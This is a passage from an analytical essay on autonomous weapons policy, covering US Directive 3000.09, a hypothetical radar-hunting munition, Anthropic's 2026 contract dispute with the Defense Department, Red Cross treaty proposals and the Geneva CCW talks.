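US policy uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. They have also said that judgment does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander can exercise it by deciding where and when to launch.

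The directive does not require a person in the loop, although people often describe it that way, and it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It does impose conditions:

- Developers must test a system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The system must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.
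- Operators must have training and an interface they can understand.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before anyone fields them.

The review does not apply to supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need.

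Whether the radar hunter needs senior review depends on how it is classified. The directive normally exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An officer could claim that the four known radars are such a group, but it is more natural to say that software selects the target itself when it searches 900 square kilometres and takes whichever radar it finds first. If the weapon passed the review, its two-hour limit and bounded search area could satisfy the directive, provided that they reflected the commander's intentions. The weapon would probably also be acceptable under Horowitz and Scharre's account, but it would not be under Sharkey's.

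The directive is also a policy rather than a law, so the department that follows it can rewrite it. This became important in early 2026, in an argument between the department and one of its suppliers.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's contracts for artificial intelligence. The department already used Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

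Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. His main argument on weapons was that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and did not call them wrong in themselves. He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

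The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. When Anthropic kept its exceptions, Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

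Going by these statements, neither side wanted to put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon at the time, but they disagreed about who could rule it out. The department had a reasonable point that voters can hold a government to account for its wars but not a software company, and that a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier will object. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it may appear. No American law requires a person to approve each attack, and Directive 3000.09 would allow the radar hunter.

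Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is also narrower than Sharkey's or Schwarz's. It is close to Horowitz and Scharre's requirement that weapons be soundly designed and tested, and good enough test results would remove most of it. However, Amodei added that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show, but he left open what proper oversight would be.

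### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to set these limits rather than leaving them to each government. In March 2026 it restated two prohibitions that it has proposed since 2021 (ICRC, 2026). One would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

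For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and area of use. In 2021 it also called for restricting them to situations without civilians, and for supervision that lets people intervene in time. In a further August paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended confining such weapons to "military objectives by nature". An air-defence radar or a tank meets that description, but a bridge or a lorry becomes a military objective only through its use or location, which a sensor can rarely establish.

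The prohibitions would therefore allow the radar hunter if its makers could show that it behaved predictably. It would still breach the limits, because two hours is a long time, 900 square kilometres is a large area, families are present, and nobody can intervene. The proposal turns the demand for control into features that an inspector could measure, such as duration and area. But it does not set the maximums, which negotiators would have to decide.

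Ronald Arkin's argument counts against the ban on targeting people, since the ban would rule out a robot that chose targets more carefully than soldiers do. To defend the ban, the Red Cross relies on the arguments about responsibility and dignity that Arkin's critics make. It also prefers to act early, and cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used them in war. Armies already use radar-hunting munitions, and a rule that outlaws a weapon in service has opponents from the start.

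### The talks in Geneva

The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. The treaty's 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

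The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) gives the fullest description of what they agreed. The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system is close to the American one, but it excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. The radar hunter fits this definition more clearly than it fits the American one, because nobody decides when it will strike.

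The experts also said that states should use such weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Much of this matches what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for, but the ICRC objected that the experts had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on the content of any prohibition. A proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

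On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, called on the treaty's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for their review conference, with several proposals for what the experts should do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the proposal by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee.

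| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | "Instrument" of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia also maintained that existing law covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections. The seven states on the other side answered that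 negotiators should settle the remaining questions instead of repeating the same discussion. Most governments at the conference agreed with them that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Supporters of a treaty made concessions during the last night. Løvold (2026) traces the changes to the draft in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. By about two in the morning, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions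 and restrictions was gone.

The adopted decision requires the experts to draft an instrument by consensus but leaves its nature open. The instrument is to specify how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts will also consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

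The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is a real but small step, because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself instead of elements of one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Schwarz called the result a "damp squib outcome" and questioned whether this forum could still work. Her doubt is well founded, since the same states will need to agree again in 2028, and the United States and Russia have given no sign of changing their minds.

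Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that it allows a state to propose a protocol in writing and requires a conference if a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree. The 98 sympathetic states might supply those votes, although a state that is open to negotiations may not be willing to request them against American and Russian opposition. The consensus rule could still prevent the conference from adopting a text. States could avoid that rule by negotiating outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

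A protocol or a separate treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The Japanese article, which favours keeping the major powers in the talks, argues that Japan would then accept limits that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons. The mine ban offers some evidence that a treaty could still be worthwhile. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet most of the world's states did, and for many years the use and production of mines fell sharply. But a mine is much easier to recognise than an autonomous weapon. A munition that needs an officer's approval before it dives can look identical from outside to one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second.
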